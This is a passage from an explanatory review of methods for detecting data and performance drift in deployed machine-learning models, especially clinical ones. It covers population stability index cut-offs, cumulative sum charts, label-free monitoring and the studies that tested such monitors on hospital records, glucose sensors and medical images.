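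These cut-offs are conventions. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to an example in a 1994 book by Lewis, who did not formulate a statistical test. The documentation for the statistics program Minitab, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2 instead of 0.25. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use the cut-offs without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

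Both rates depend on the number of cases. If nothing has changed and the reference shares are known exactly, the index averages about (B − 1)/n for B bins and n recent cases. With ten equal bins and 100 cases, that average is 0.09, and the index exceeds 0.10 by chance about a third of the time. With a million cases, even a very small change in the index is statistically significant. In the example above, the index would still fall under "no action" if a high-risk group had grown by 100,000 people. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes work showing that the critical value should fall as the sample size grows and rise with the number of bins.

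Empty bins cause another problem. If a bin that used to contain cases has no recent ones, the logarithm is infinite. Potgieter and colleagues' version of the formula leaves such a bin out, so a group that disappears completely adds nothing directly to the index.

Potgieter and colleagues propose that operators first decide how much any bin's share of the cases may change, say by two percentage points, and then test whether the actual change is larger. The test's critical values depend on the number of cases and bins. Unlike a fixed cut-off, this approach separates the size of a change from the strength of the evidence for it. Operators still have to choose the tolerance, preferably by working out how a change of that size would affect the model's predictions.

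### Tracking errors as labels arrive

When labels are available, operators can monitor the model's performance directly. A simple method, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when one period's value is more than about three standard deviations from its target. It responds to large jumps but can miss a small change that persists.

The cumulative sum chart adds up the evidence over time:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − target − allowance)

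Here x(t) is the error rate in week t. The target is the normal error rate, and the allowance is the excess that operators are willing to ignore in any one week. The sum starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a long run of good weeks does not delay the response to a later problem. Suppose that the target is 10%, the allowance is 2 points and the alarm limit is 8:

| Week | Error rate | Calculation | S(t) |
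|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0 + 11 − 10 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 14% | 0 + 14 − 10 − 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 15% | 2 + 15 − 10 − 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 16% | 5 + 16 − 10 − 2 | 9 |

The alarm comes in week four. If the clinic has 200 labelled cases a week, a Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm, because its limit, three standard deviations above the target, is 16.4%.

The chart's settings have to suit the number of labels. With 200 cases a week and a true error rate of 10%, this chart would raise a false alarm once in several decades. With 50 cases a week, it would raise one about every 35 weeks, because the weekly error rate varies more. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but delay real ones. Late labels add to the delay. If the outcome is death within 30 days, the alarm for week four comes about a month later.

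The overall error rate can also stay the same while the rates in particular groups change. If the error rate rises from 8% to 12% among women and falls from 8% to 4% among men, and the groups are equally large, the overall rate stays at 8%. To catch such changes, Dolin and colleagues suggest marking each prediction as right or wrong and testing whether the joint distribution of this mark and the patients' characteristics has changed. The test can also detect a change when only the mix of patients has changed, so operators still have to find out for which group the predictions have become worse.

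### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a model is calibrated, operators can estimate its accuracy before any labels arrive by averaging the probabilities it assigns to its chosen answers. If that probability is 95% for half the new cases and 65% for the other half, the estimated accuracy is 80%. Operators can estimate the Brier score in the same way by averaging p(1 − p), the expected score of a calibrated prediction p.

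This works only if the model is still calibrated on the new cases, and a shift can make it miscalibrated. In the earlier clinic example, the risks of marker carriers and non-carriers swapped while the predictions stayed at 30% and 10%. The estimated Brier score would have remained at (0.21 + 0.09)/2 = 0.15, although the actual score had risen to 0.19.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model on labelled cases to predict the deployed model's errors. They choose a threshold for the predicted error so that most cases above it actually have large errors. After deployment, they track the share of new cases above the threshold and raise an alarm if it clearly exceeds the original rate of large errors.

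The second model can be inaccurate as long as it tends to rank cases with large errors above the others. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire. They removed most examples of certain groups from the training data, then gradually brought these groups back in simulated use. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. Even so, in most tests no more than a quarter of the flagged cases were false alarms, though this sometimes reached 40%. The method caught between 40% and 90% of the cases with large errors.

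The method's limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that cases flagged despite having small errors do not become more common in use, which nobody can check without labels. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this always holds, but they found only small violations. The tests also favoured the method, because the second model learned from separate labelled data that appears to have still included the missing groups, so it could learn where the deployed model was weak. It would not have had that help with an entirely new disease. It also cannot respond to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome if the inputs look the same as before.

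A few labels can correct such an estimate. Suppose a large language model checks 10,000 answers from a deployed system and judges 12% of them wrong. People check a random 200 of those answers and find 15% wrong, while the language model had judged 11% of the same 200 wrong. Adding the 4-point difference to the original 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%. The correction is most precise when the language model and the people seldom disagree.

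*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines human labels with machine-made ones to monitor Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions. After 200 time steps, the experimenters began adding questions that a larger model had also failed to answer. Combining the labels significantly shortened the average time to an alarm, and more capable labelling models gave tighter estimates. The experimenters had chosen the new questions for their difficulty, so the drop in performance was probably larger than in most gradual drift.

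### Significant changes and harmful changes

With enough data, almost any change is statistically significant. Suppose patients' average age rises from 60.0 to 60.2 years, with a standard deviation of 15. With 100,000 patients in each window, the difference is about three standard errors. A test would detect it, though it is unlikely to matter to any prediction.

Even an obvious change in the inputs may do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a small neural network on clean MNIST digits and then tested it on digits that were blurred, crossed by a zigzag line, or moved within the frame. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance of 10%, although this was arguably the least troublesome change for a human reader. In a similar test with colour photographs, only the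 densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently did harm.

A change can also be harmful without being visible in the inputs, as in the clinic example. Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a shift in the data and then, if there is one, for a loss of performance. This order can reduce the number of labels a hospital needs. But the tests for a shift must include one on inputs and outcomes together, as theirs do, because input tests alone would miss some harmful shifts.

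For the performance test, Dolin and colleagues set a tolerance τ in advance, based on what would matter clinically. The test raises an alarm only if the evidence shows that performance has fallen by more than τ. They describe this as useful for demonstrating that performance has been sustained, but that claim is too strong, because a test with few labels can easily miss a large drop. If τ is 5 points and accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, a test at the 5% level with 100 labelled cases would miss the drop more than half the time. To show that a model is still safe, operators would have to start from the opposite hypothesis, that performance has fallen by more than τ, and collect enough labels to reject it.

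### Repeated tests and guaranteed error rates

Repeating a drift test makes a false alarm more likely. If operators run a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week for a year on independent data, and nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If they test 50 inputs separately each week, they should expect about 130 false alarms a year.

Dividing the permitted error among the tests solves this, but Podkopaev and Ramdas show that it makes real changes harder to detect. They describe a scheme that gives the i-th test a share of 6/(π²i²), because these shares never add up to more than 1, however long the testing continues. With a total permitted error of 5%, the 52nd weekly test would have to be significant at about the 0.001% level. The correction does not account for the overlap between successive tests on accumulating data.

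One recommended method is a sequential test, which operators can check as often as they like. The test uses held-out data to calculate an upper bound on the model's original error rate. It also calculates a lower bound on the error rate in deployment that is valid at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. If the error rate never rises by more than that tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen level δ.

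In the earlier worked example, a diagnostic model's error rate was 8.5% in the original population and 22.5% in the new one. Suppose developers measured the 8.5% on 1,000 cases, δ is 5%, divided equally between the two bounds, and the tolerance is 5 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, the upper bound on the old error rate is 12.8%, so the lower bound on the new one must exceed 17.8% to trigger the alarm. If operators check after every 100 labelled cases and divide the permitted error as above, an observed error rate of 22.5% triggers the alarm after about 2,400 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that account for the variance of the errors. In their simulations, these bounds reduced the margin for 1,000 held-out cases to about 2.5 points, compared with 4.3 here, and triggered alarms much earlier.

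The test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly if errors increase after the model has worked well for a long time. After 10,000 cases with an error rate of 8.5%, it would take almost 20,000 more at 22.5% to bring the average up to 17.8%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest that operators can instead start a new test at every time step and respond to whichever raises an alarm first. This no longer limits the probability of ever having a false alarm, but the average time to one is at least 1/δ steps. With weekly steps and a δ of 1%, that is at least 100 weeks.

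Dolin and colleagues argue more broadly for tests with stated error rates, because hospital staff can decide in advance how many false alarms to accept and others can reproduce the result. They argue that such tests fit the FDA's guidelines, which call for statistically valid monitoring of performance in actual use. They compare the tests with continual learning, in which the model updates itself as labels arrive. An updating model may adapt faster, but it can also learn from noise, and auditors may find it hard to establish which version made a given prediction. Most of the tests they describe compare two fixed windows of data, with repeated looks as one way to reduce the number of labels needed. Operators who want to check continuously need sequential tests.

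All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. The tests that Dolin and colleagues describe require independent draws from one distribution within each window. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows the distribution to keep changing during deployment, but it requires independent cases, a loss with a known maximum, and true labels, which may arrive late. Hospital data can violate independence because the same patients return and an outbreak affects many people at once. If the errors of neighbouring cases are correlated, 1,000 cases carry less information than 1,000 independent ones, and false alarms become more frequent. The labelled cases must also be representative of the unlabelled ones. If doctors order biopsies only for suspicious scans, the labels measure the error rate only on those scans, and no sequential method corrects for this.

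### Measuring shifts in users' prompts

Language models take text as input, so operators need a way to compare collections of prompts. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied about 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They built 192 pairs of training and test sets that differed in time, user group or location, and compared 1,000 prompts from each set.

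Their most useful measure was MAUVE. It turns prompts into embeddings, sorts them into clusters, and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two sets. A value near 1 means the sets are very similar, and a value near 0 means they hardly overlap. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. Perplexity stayed close to its value for randomly chosen sets, perhaps because the models had already been trained on so much varied text.

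To test whether the shifts did harm, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the training data in each pair. They compared each fine-tuned model with one trained on the same kind of prompts as the test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which gave the better answer. This resembles measuring excess loss, since both models answer the same prompts.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Shifted model loses | Shifted model wins |
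|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The measured shift did not predict the harm across these categories. User groups differed least by MAUVE, yet their models lost about twice as often as those tested on later prompts. An operator who set one MAUVE threshold for all kinds of shift would have worried more about changes over time than about new users. Within the time category, however, both the shift and the losses grew as the gap lengthened.

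The loss rates are not fully comparable, however. For the time tests, the comparison model learned from all months up to and including the test month. In a test on month 7 (the eighth month, counting from 0), only about an eighth of its training prompts came from that month, so it had less of an advantage than a model trained entirely on the user group being tested. The one-sided results for user groups and locations also need a control. Two models trained on different samples from the same group should win about equally often, and a large imbalance would suggest a problem in the comparison.

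Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts to see what had changed. Later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions, while heavy users often reused the same template. This reuse may explain part of the one-sided results, because a model fine-tuned on a heavy user's prompts could be tested on nearly identical ones.

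## What drift monitoring has found in healthcare

Hospitals keep dated records of what they measured, what they did and what happened to the patient. Researchers can use these records to check whether drift tests detect real changes, and whether those changes affect a model's predictions.

### Why clinical data drift

Almost everything a clinical model relies on can change while a hospital is using it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the age distribution of recorded US cases kept changing. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) describe research showing that these changes distorted estimates of how much the death rate had improved. If younger people make up more of the cases, the overall death rate falls even when treatment is no better.

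New treatment protocols and payment rules change which tests doctors order. Laboratories replace their assays, the procedures for measuring substances in blood, and radiology departments buy new scanners. Coding rules change, as in the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10. A glucose sensor lasts one or two weeks, and its replacement may read slightly differently. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that differences between sensors and devices have historically shifted readings by up to 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a large error when the threshold for dangerously low glucose is 70 mg/dL.

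In 2008, the hospital behind MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records, changed its electronic record system. In 2019, Nestor and colleagues found that the AUROC of models predicting death fell suddenly at the time of the change, as Zhou and colleagues recount. Nestor's team found the drop years later in stored data, so it is evidence of what would have happened to a model in use, not of harm to patients.

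### Drift in real hospital records

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for many such changes at once. They used records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Each day, their model, a neural network for sequences, used 91 items such as laboratory results and transfusions to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. They trained it on records up to 2018, then replayed the records from 2019 and 2020 as if the model were in use.

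To detect drift, they reduced each patient's record to the model's output, an idea taken from black-box shift estimation, and compared groups of outputs using maximum mean discrepancy. They chose this combination because it was the best at detecting artificial changes, such as added noise. The method doesn't require knowing the new patients' outcomes.

| Change tested | Did the detector find a shift? |
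|---|---|
| Women compared with men | No |
| Age groups under 65 | Yes, and larger for younger groups |
| Patients admitted from nursing homes or acute care | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin assay (heart damage) at two hospitals | No |
| Fewer BNP tests (heart failure) and D-dimer tests (blood clots) at one hospital | Yes |
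| COVID-19 pandemic, taken as a whole | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic, in 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The two pandemic results show how much the choice of time window matters. The shift in April 2020 coincided with the first wave of infections and Ontario's first lockdown. Averaging over several months can hide a few unusual weeks. A plausible explanation for the troponin result is that the detector monitors only the model's outputs, so a new assay that hardly changed them would not trigger it.

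Subasri and colleagues report that the shifts they found lowered the model's AUROC, its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), or both. AUPRC depends more on how many of the patients with high scores die. When they moved the model from community to academic hospitals, AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07 but AUPRC fell by 0.26, so an operator who watched only AUROC would have thought the model had improved.

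AUROC fell most in particular groups of patients. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The BNP change also lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. (The paper is inconsistent about which test changed in 2015 and which in 2018.) These falls include any difference in how hard the patients were to predict, so they are not excess losses.

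In the replayed period, Subasri and colleagues also updated the model on recent patients whenever the detector raised an alarm. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Updating for too long made the model forget what it had learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

The study's main result is that, during the pandemic, updating the model raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. This is hard to accept because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to chance. Yet the study reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for individual groups of diagnoses on test data from 2019 and 2020. The researchers also seem to have tuned the updating procedure on the same eighteen months they used to measure the gain, which would make the gain look larger. It is plausible that updating helped, but the study gives no reliable estimate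 of how much.

A detector that doesn't need outcomes might give a warning before performance visibly falls. Fernández-Narro and colleagues looked for such a warning in MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III, using 239,246 hospital admissions from 2008 to 2019. They trained separate models on each year's admissions to predict death in hospital, then tested every model on all twelve years.

The models did best on years that used the same coding system as their training year, even though the researchers had grouped the codes into broad chapters, most of them common to both systems. Models trained under a test year's coding system did better on that year than models trained under the other system, so harder-to-predict patients in some years cannot explain the pattern. The death rate stayed stable throughout, so a hospital that monitored only that rate would have missed the problem.

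Fernández-Narro and colleagues then sorted the years into two clusters, once by the models' input data and once by their performance. Sorting by input data gave 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. Sorting by the sensitivity of one type of model (the share of deaths it predicted) gave 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. The two groupings differ only in where 2014 falls, and a standard test of association between them gives a p-value of about 0.02.

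The p-value is weaker evidence than it seems. Any two measures that each split the twelve years into two blocks, with the splits near the middle and within a year of each other, would give a p-value about this small. Anything else that changed once at the hospital around 2014 would have shown the same association with performance. The test also treats the years as independent, although neighbouring years resemble each other.

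The study also does not show that monitoring would give a warning in time to act. It compared the two patterns after the fact and did not use one year's inputs to forecast the next year's performance. The admission dates are too imprecise to establish which change came first.

### Large shifts that do little harm, and small ones that do

A drift warning is useful only if the size of a shift is related to how much it harms the model's performance. Leung and colleagues tested this on a model that uses glucose sensor readings to predict whether a person with type 1 diabetes will have dangerously low glucose within the next hour. Their data came from 225 adults whose sensors took a reading every five minutes for about six months. On people whose data were not used to train it, the model had an AUROC of 0.946, predicted 90% of the cases in which low glucose followed, and gave no warning in 84.5%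 of the others.

Data from a glucose sensor can drift because either the user or the device changes. Leung and colleagues studied user changes with real periods when people's glucose was unusually high, low or variable, or when they wore the sensor less. They simulated device changes by altering the readings. In each case, they averaged the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the new data and the training data over the model's 29 inputs. This measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones.

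| Change | Real or simulated | Average divergence | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose generally high | Real | 0.009 | AUROC rises, but the model misses more low-glucose events |
| Sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high | Simulated | 0.020 | AUROC steady, but the model misses many more events |
| Glucose highly variable | Real | 0.042 | The model catches more events |
| Sensor in use 10–20% of the time | Real | 0.053 | No clear loss |
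| Random noise of 5% added to readings | Simulated | 0.144 | AUROC falls and false warnings increase |

An alarm set at a divergence of 0.03 would have gone off for highly variable glucose and low sensor use, neither of which clearly did harm, but would have missed the faulty sensor. Adjusting the measure for the number of readings leaves the five changes in the same order, so it would not have helped.

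The model's inner workings explain much of this. It relies mainly on the current reading and how fast the reading is changing, so gaps in the past week's data distort many of its inputs without much effect on its predictions. Noise is harmful because it looks like sudden drops in glucose. (The paper contradicts itself on whether noise raised or lowered the share of events that the model caught.)

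The sensor that reads 20 mg/dL too high is the most worrying case, because someone whose glucose is really 75 sees a reassuring 95. Adding the same amount to every reading largely preserves the ranking, so AUROC, the most popular performance measure, hardly changes. But fewer cases reach the model's fixed warning threshold, so it issues fewer warnings. Both the divergence and AUROC would have given a false impression of safety.

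Simulated faults can be more severe than real ones. In a separate analysis, Leung and colleagues followed the model for up to 150 days after its training period and found only a small, gradual decline.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, October 2026) tested the difference between a shift and its consequences more exactly. It calls a shift detectable if a statistical test can find it, task-relevant if it changes what the classifier uses to produce its answers, and harmful if it worsens a stated measure of performance.

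They took two public classifiers that detect signs of disease in chest X-rays and altered the images in 30 ways, applying ten changes, such as brightness, blur and rotation, at three levels each. For each classifier, they set up two monitors that used maximum mean discrepancy to compare 200 altered images with 200 reference images. One monitor used the classifier's internal representation of each image, a list of 1,024 numbers condensed to 64. The other used the classifier's output scores for five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

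Across the two classifiers and 30 alterations, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, both raised false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. The representation monitor is more sensitive, but Badea and colleagues showed that some of the changes it detects cannot matter.

The last step of these classifiers is a weighted sum. If h is the representation of an image, the output scores are z = W·h + b, where W and b are fixed numbers learned in training. Any change δ for which W·δ = 0 leaves the scores unchanged, because W·(h + δ) + b = W·h + b. For example, if a score is the sum of two numbers, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 does not change it. Badea and colleagues added such changes, in three sizes, to the representations in both classifiers. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six tests,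 the output monitor raised none, and the Brier score was effectively unchanged.

For a typical real alteration to an image, about 87% of the change in the representation, measured by squared size, was in directions that had no effect on the five scores.

In a follow-up with two newer classifiers, Badea and colleagues shifted each one's output scores directly by three different amounts. The representation monitor missed all six changes, including the four larger ones, which worsened the Brier score. The output monitor caught those four.

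They also tested whether the size of a shift could predict the harm. They fitted a simple formula to nine of the ten kinds of alteration in one classifier, then used it to predict the rise in the Brier score for the tenth kind in the other classifier. The formula's typical error was 0.007 when it used the average movement in the predicted probabilities, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average harm from the other nine kinds. When the formula used either summary of the representation instead, it did not do significantly better than that guess.

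However, the ranking depends on how harm is measured. The representation monitor's signal best predicted a fall in AUROC, while the average movement in probabilities did worse than the simple guess. Badea and colleagues had planned only the Brier score analysis in advance, so the AUROC result is tentative, but it is still a good reason to choose a performance measure before choosing a monitor.

The study's two main classifiers had average AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 set in its protocol. Badea and colleagues disclosed this, kept the classifiers and narrowed their claims. The result about harmless changes follows from the algebra, so it does not depend on accuracy, and it also held in the two newer classifiers, which met the minimum. The predictions of harm are less certain. Artificial blur may also be unlike anything that happens in a hospital.

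*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined real drift in chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged. It found that monitoring performance alone is a poor way to detect data drift, and that detection depends heavily on the number of images and which patients they come from.

### Delay and false alarms

An operator also needs to know how long a monitor takes to respond, but neither the glucose study nor the chest X-ray study measured this. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues measured it for cumulative sum charts, which add up small deviations until the total reaches a limit, in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (July 2026). They used a public collection of mammograms and a model that detects breast cancer, and tracked the share of examinations that the model classified as negative.

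The chart detected a sudden drift of 1.5 standard deviations after an average of five days. False alarms were about 293 days apart. Prathapan and colleagues expect almost no false alarms in a 60-day period with an average of 40 examinations a day.

The size of the change that a chart can detect in five days depends on the number of examinations per day, because the standard deviation of a daily rate shrinks as that number grows. Suppose a model normally calls 90% of mammograms negative. With 40 examinations a day, chance alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, so a drift of 1.5 standard deviations is a fall to about 83%. With ten a day, it is a fall to about 76%. A small clinic using the same chart could therefore be slow to notice a change that a large hospital would catch within the week. Gradual drift would take longer to detect in either place.

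Prathapan and colleagues point out that such a chart can work without ground-truth labels. For example, it can track the share of negative results, which requires only the model's outputs. But that share also changes when the mix of patients changes. If a clinic starts to receive more women with suspicious symptoms, the share of negative results should fall, and the alarm would be caused by a change in the patients rather than a fault in the model.

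*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on simulated drift, reduces this problem by first estimating each patient's chance of a positive result from facts such as age and sex. Its chart then accumulates evidence that the odds of a positive result have become double or half what was expected. This method can adjust for an older population, but not for a rise in disease among patients of the same age and sex.

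The Toronto study reports the month of the pandemic shift but not the detection delay in days. Its 14-day window limits how quickly it can detect a sudden change, because a week after the change, half the patients in the window still date from before it. Subasri and colleagues tested every day for about 550 days and found that a significance threshold of 1% worked best for triggering updates. At that threshold, daily tests would produce five or six false alarms on average even if nothing had changed, though these would tend to cluster because the windows overlap. Each false alarm would trigger an unnecessary update to the model.

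### Checking each scan as it arrives

Even a five-day delay means doctors read several days of scans with a faulty model. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a May 2026 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a way to question individual results immediately. Radiology accounted for about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. According to Stanford HAI, most of the systems in use lack robust performance monitoring. Hospitals usually check a small sample of old cases by hand. They also cannot look inside a commercial product, which rules out most technical methods of estimating its uncertainty.

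*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The method needs nothing from the product except its answer. The team trained five models of its own for the same task, using up to 18,370 public examinations, and these models read each new scan alongside the product. The more of them agree with the product, the more confidence a radiologist can have in its answer.

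They tested this on 2,919 examinations, of which 1,315 showed bleeding, with a product that the FDA had cleared:

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of trouble. But in 138 cases, almost a quarter of the product's 592 errors, all five models made the same mistake as the product. The published counts match the total of 1,315 bleeds only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the product's answers. On that reading, 117 of the 138 were bleeds that the product and all five models missed. Most were very small or faint, so a radiologist could easily miss them too, and the models' agreement would have given the radiologist extra reassurance that nothing was there. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

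The benefit also depends on how common bleeding is. Fang and colleagues calculated the effect of having radiologists look more closely at the scans with the least agreement. Where 5% of patients have a bleed, the accuracy of the product's positive answers would rise by 38% in relative terms, from about 46% to 63% by the counts above, and only 0.14% of cases would need an unnecessary review. The accuracy of its negative answers, already 98% at that prevalence, would rise by only 0.4%, and 1.4% of cases would need an unnecessary review. At a prevalence of 30%, extra review was worthwhile for both kinds of answer.

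These gains are upper limits because the calculation assumes that radiologists correct every flagged error and never change a right answer. No radiologist worked with the system in the study.

The study did not test drift either. Fang and colleagues suggest that hospitals could track agreement among the six models over days or months, since a change might reveal new scanners or different patients. That should work if the new conditions affect the models differently. If a new scanner setting caused all six to miss small bleeds, they would still agree, and the monitor would show high confidence even though the product had become worse.

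### Real drift, labels and patients' outcomes

The studies differ in how close they come to the situation of a hospital that has to detect drift as it happens:

| Study | Drift | Use of verified outcomes | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subasri and colleagues | Real, in replayed records | To measure harm and update the model, not to detect drift | Month of the pandemic shift |
| Fernández-Narro and colleagues | Real | To train and score the yearly models | Comparison after the fact |
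| Leung and colleagues | Real for users, simulated for sensors | To measure harm | Not tested |
| Prathapan and colleagues | Sudden drift of a set size | Optional | Five-day delay, 293 days between false alarms |
| Badea and colleagues | Simulated | To measure harm, not to detect drift | Delay not tested |
| Fang and colleagues | None | To train the five models and score the results | Immediate for each scan, untested over time |

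The studies with real drift have the weakest information about delay because measuring it requires knowing when the change began. Researchers can easily tell if they caused the change themselves, but in hospital records the start is often unclear, or several things change together. The best available estimate of the delay, five days, therefore comes from a drift much cleaner than the ones in Toronto.

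All of these studies used verified outcomes somewhere, even those whose monitors work without them. Without outcomes, nobody could have found out that low sensor use was harmless or that all six models had missed the same 117 bleeds. A hospital that installs a label-free monitor won't be able to find such things out unless it also checks a sample of cases.

None of the six studies measured whether monitoring improved patients' outcomes. Patients benefit only if the monitor detects a harmful change, staff find and correct its cause, and the corrected predictions lead to better decisions. The studies cover the first step, and the Toronto replay also covers part of the second.

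A trial could compare hospitals that monitor their models with hospitals that do not, but it would have to be large. If each hospital had one harmful drift every two years, a one-year trial with ten monitored and ten unmonitored hospitals would include only about five harmful drifts that monitoring could catch.

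## What to do after a drift alarm

A drift alarm does not identify the cause of the drift, and the wrong remedy can do harm. For instance, retraining a model on data from a broken sensor fits it to the sensor's errors. Guan and colleagues compare correcting a model without knowing the cause to treating a patient without a diagnosis.

### Finding the cause

Operators should first rule out a broken data feed, because this is quick and needs no labels. They can check whether a field has stopped arriving, whether its units have changed, and whether anyone installed new software or equipment around the date of the alarm. They can also compare a few of the model's inputs with the original laboratory reports. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening model whose recall rate tripled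 after a software update to the mammography equipment, even though the model had not changed.

If the feed is sound, operators next need to find out which inputs or patient groups have changed. They can train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and see which inputs it relies on most. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tracked how much each input contributed to the predictions of an emergency-department model from before COVID-19. The contribution of respiratory inputs changed during the pandemic. In another study, a pneumonia model did worse at a new hospital, and researchers linked the drop to different policies for admitting patients to intensive care.

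Operators then need a small labelled sample. It should include extra cases from any group that has changed, but operators must weight the results to match the whole population. Suppose a changed group makes up 10% of patients, and staff label 100 cases from that group and 100 from the rest. If the model is wrong on 30% of the cases from the changed group and 10% of the others, the raw error rate is 20%, but the weighted rate for all patients is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%.

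The labels show whether performance has fallen. Dolin and colleagues describe one test for a drop larger than a set tolerance and another for performance below a fixed minimum. A model whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 88% fails the first test if the tolerance is 5 points, but passes the second if the minimum is 85%.

Dolin and colleagues also propose searching for the patient group, above some minimum size, in which performance has fallen most. This search will always find a worst group, even if performance has not really fallen in any group. If 40 groups all have a true accuracy of 90%, and each has 50 labelled cases from before the alarm and 50 from after, the worst group will appear to have lost about 13 points by chance alone. Staff should therefore confirm the result on newly labelled cases from that group.

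Rotalinti and colleagues recommend a different order, checking performance first, then patients and measurements, and finally how staff assign the labels. This is sensible when labels arrive within days, but checks that don't need labels can find a fault much sooner when labels take months. In either case, a model that may be endangering patients should not stay in use while staff work through the steps.

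### Judging whether the drift is significant

The review by Rotalinti and colleagues, which appeared in *BMJ Digital Health & AI* in April 2026, also sets out a framework for deciding how seriously to take a drift. It presents the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA. The group judges a drift by four characteristics:

- velocity, which covers both its speed (days or weeks for an abrupt drift, perhaps five to ten years for a gradual one) and whether performance is getting better or worse;
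- magnitude, which might be a fall in AUROC, a calibration error, or the number of patients whose care would change;
- cause, such as a change in the population, clinical practice, measurement or labelling;
- impact, which includes patient safety, legal duties, data protection, fairness between groups and the hospital's workload.

Manufacturers decide in advance how much drift triggers a closer investigation (the warning threshold) and how much triggers an intervention (the action threshold). A sudden, large drift in a diagnostic system may justify suspending it immediately, whereas a slow, small drift in a screening system can wait for planned maintenance. The thresholds depend on which errors do more harm. More false positives may be acceptable in a screening system, while even a small rise in missed cases can be dangerous in a system used to decide who needs urgent care.

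The most useful measure of a drift's size is often the number of patients whose care would change. This count would have caught the faulty glucose sensor in the previous section, which hardly affected the AUROC. It can also reveal problems when the model is still accurate. For example, if the patient population gets older and more patients exceed a treatment threshold, a clinic may run out of appointments.

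The framework gives no numerical thresholds and no rule for combining the four characteristics, so two hospitals could reach different decisions about the same drift. Rotalinti and colleagues do not test it on past alarms. They state that a sudden, large drift from a new policy or guideline would likely trigger a model update "regardless of root cause". This would be dangerous as a general rule, because updating the model is the wrong response to a broken data feed.

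### Choosing a response

| Response | When it is suitable | Labels needed | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the input | Broken feed, changed units, new instrument | None, though a new instrument may need comparison samples | Corrects the data twice if the supplier later fixes the same fault |
| Recalibrate | Ranking still good, probabilities wrong | Hundreds to thousands | Worsens predictions for groups whose risk has not changed |
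| Retrain | Changed relation, or many cases of a new kind | Often thousands | Loses earlier knowledge or learns from misleading outcomes |
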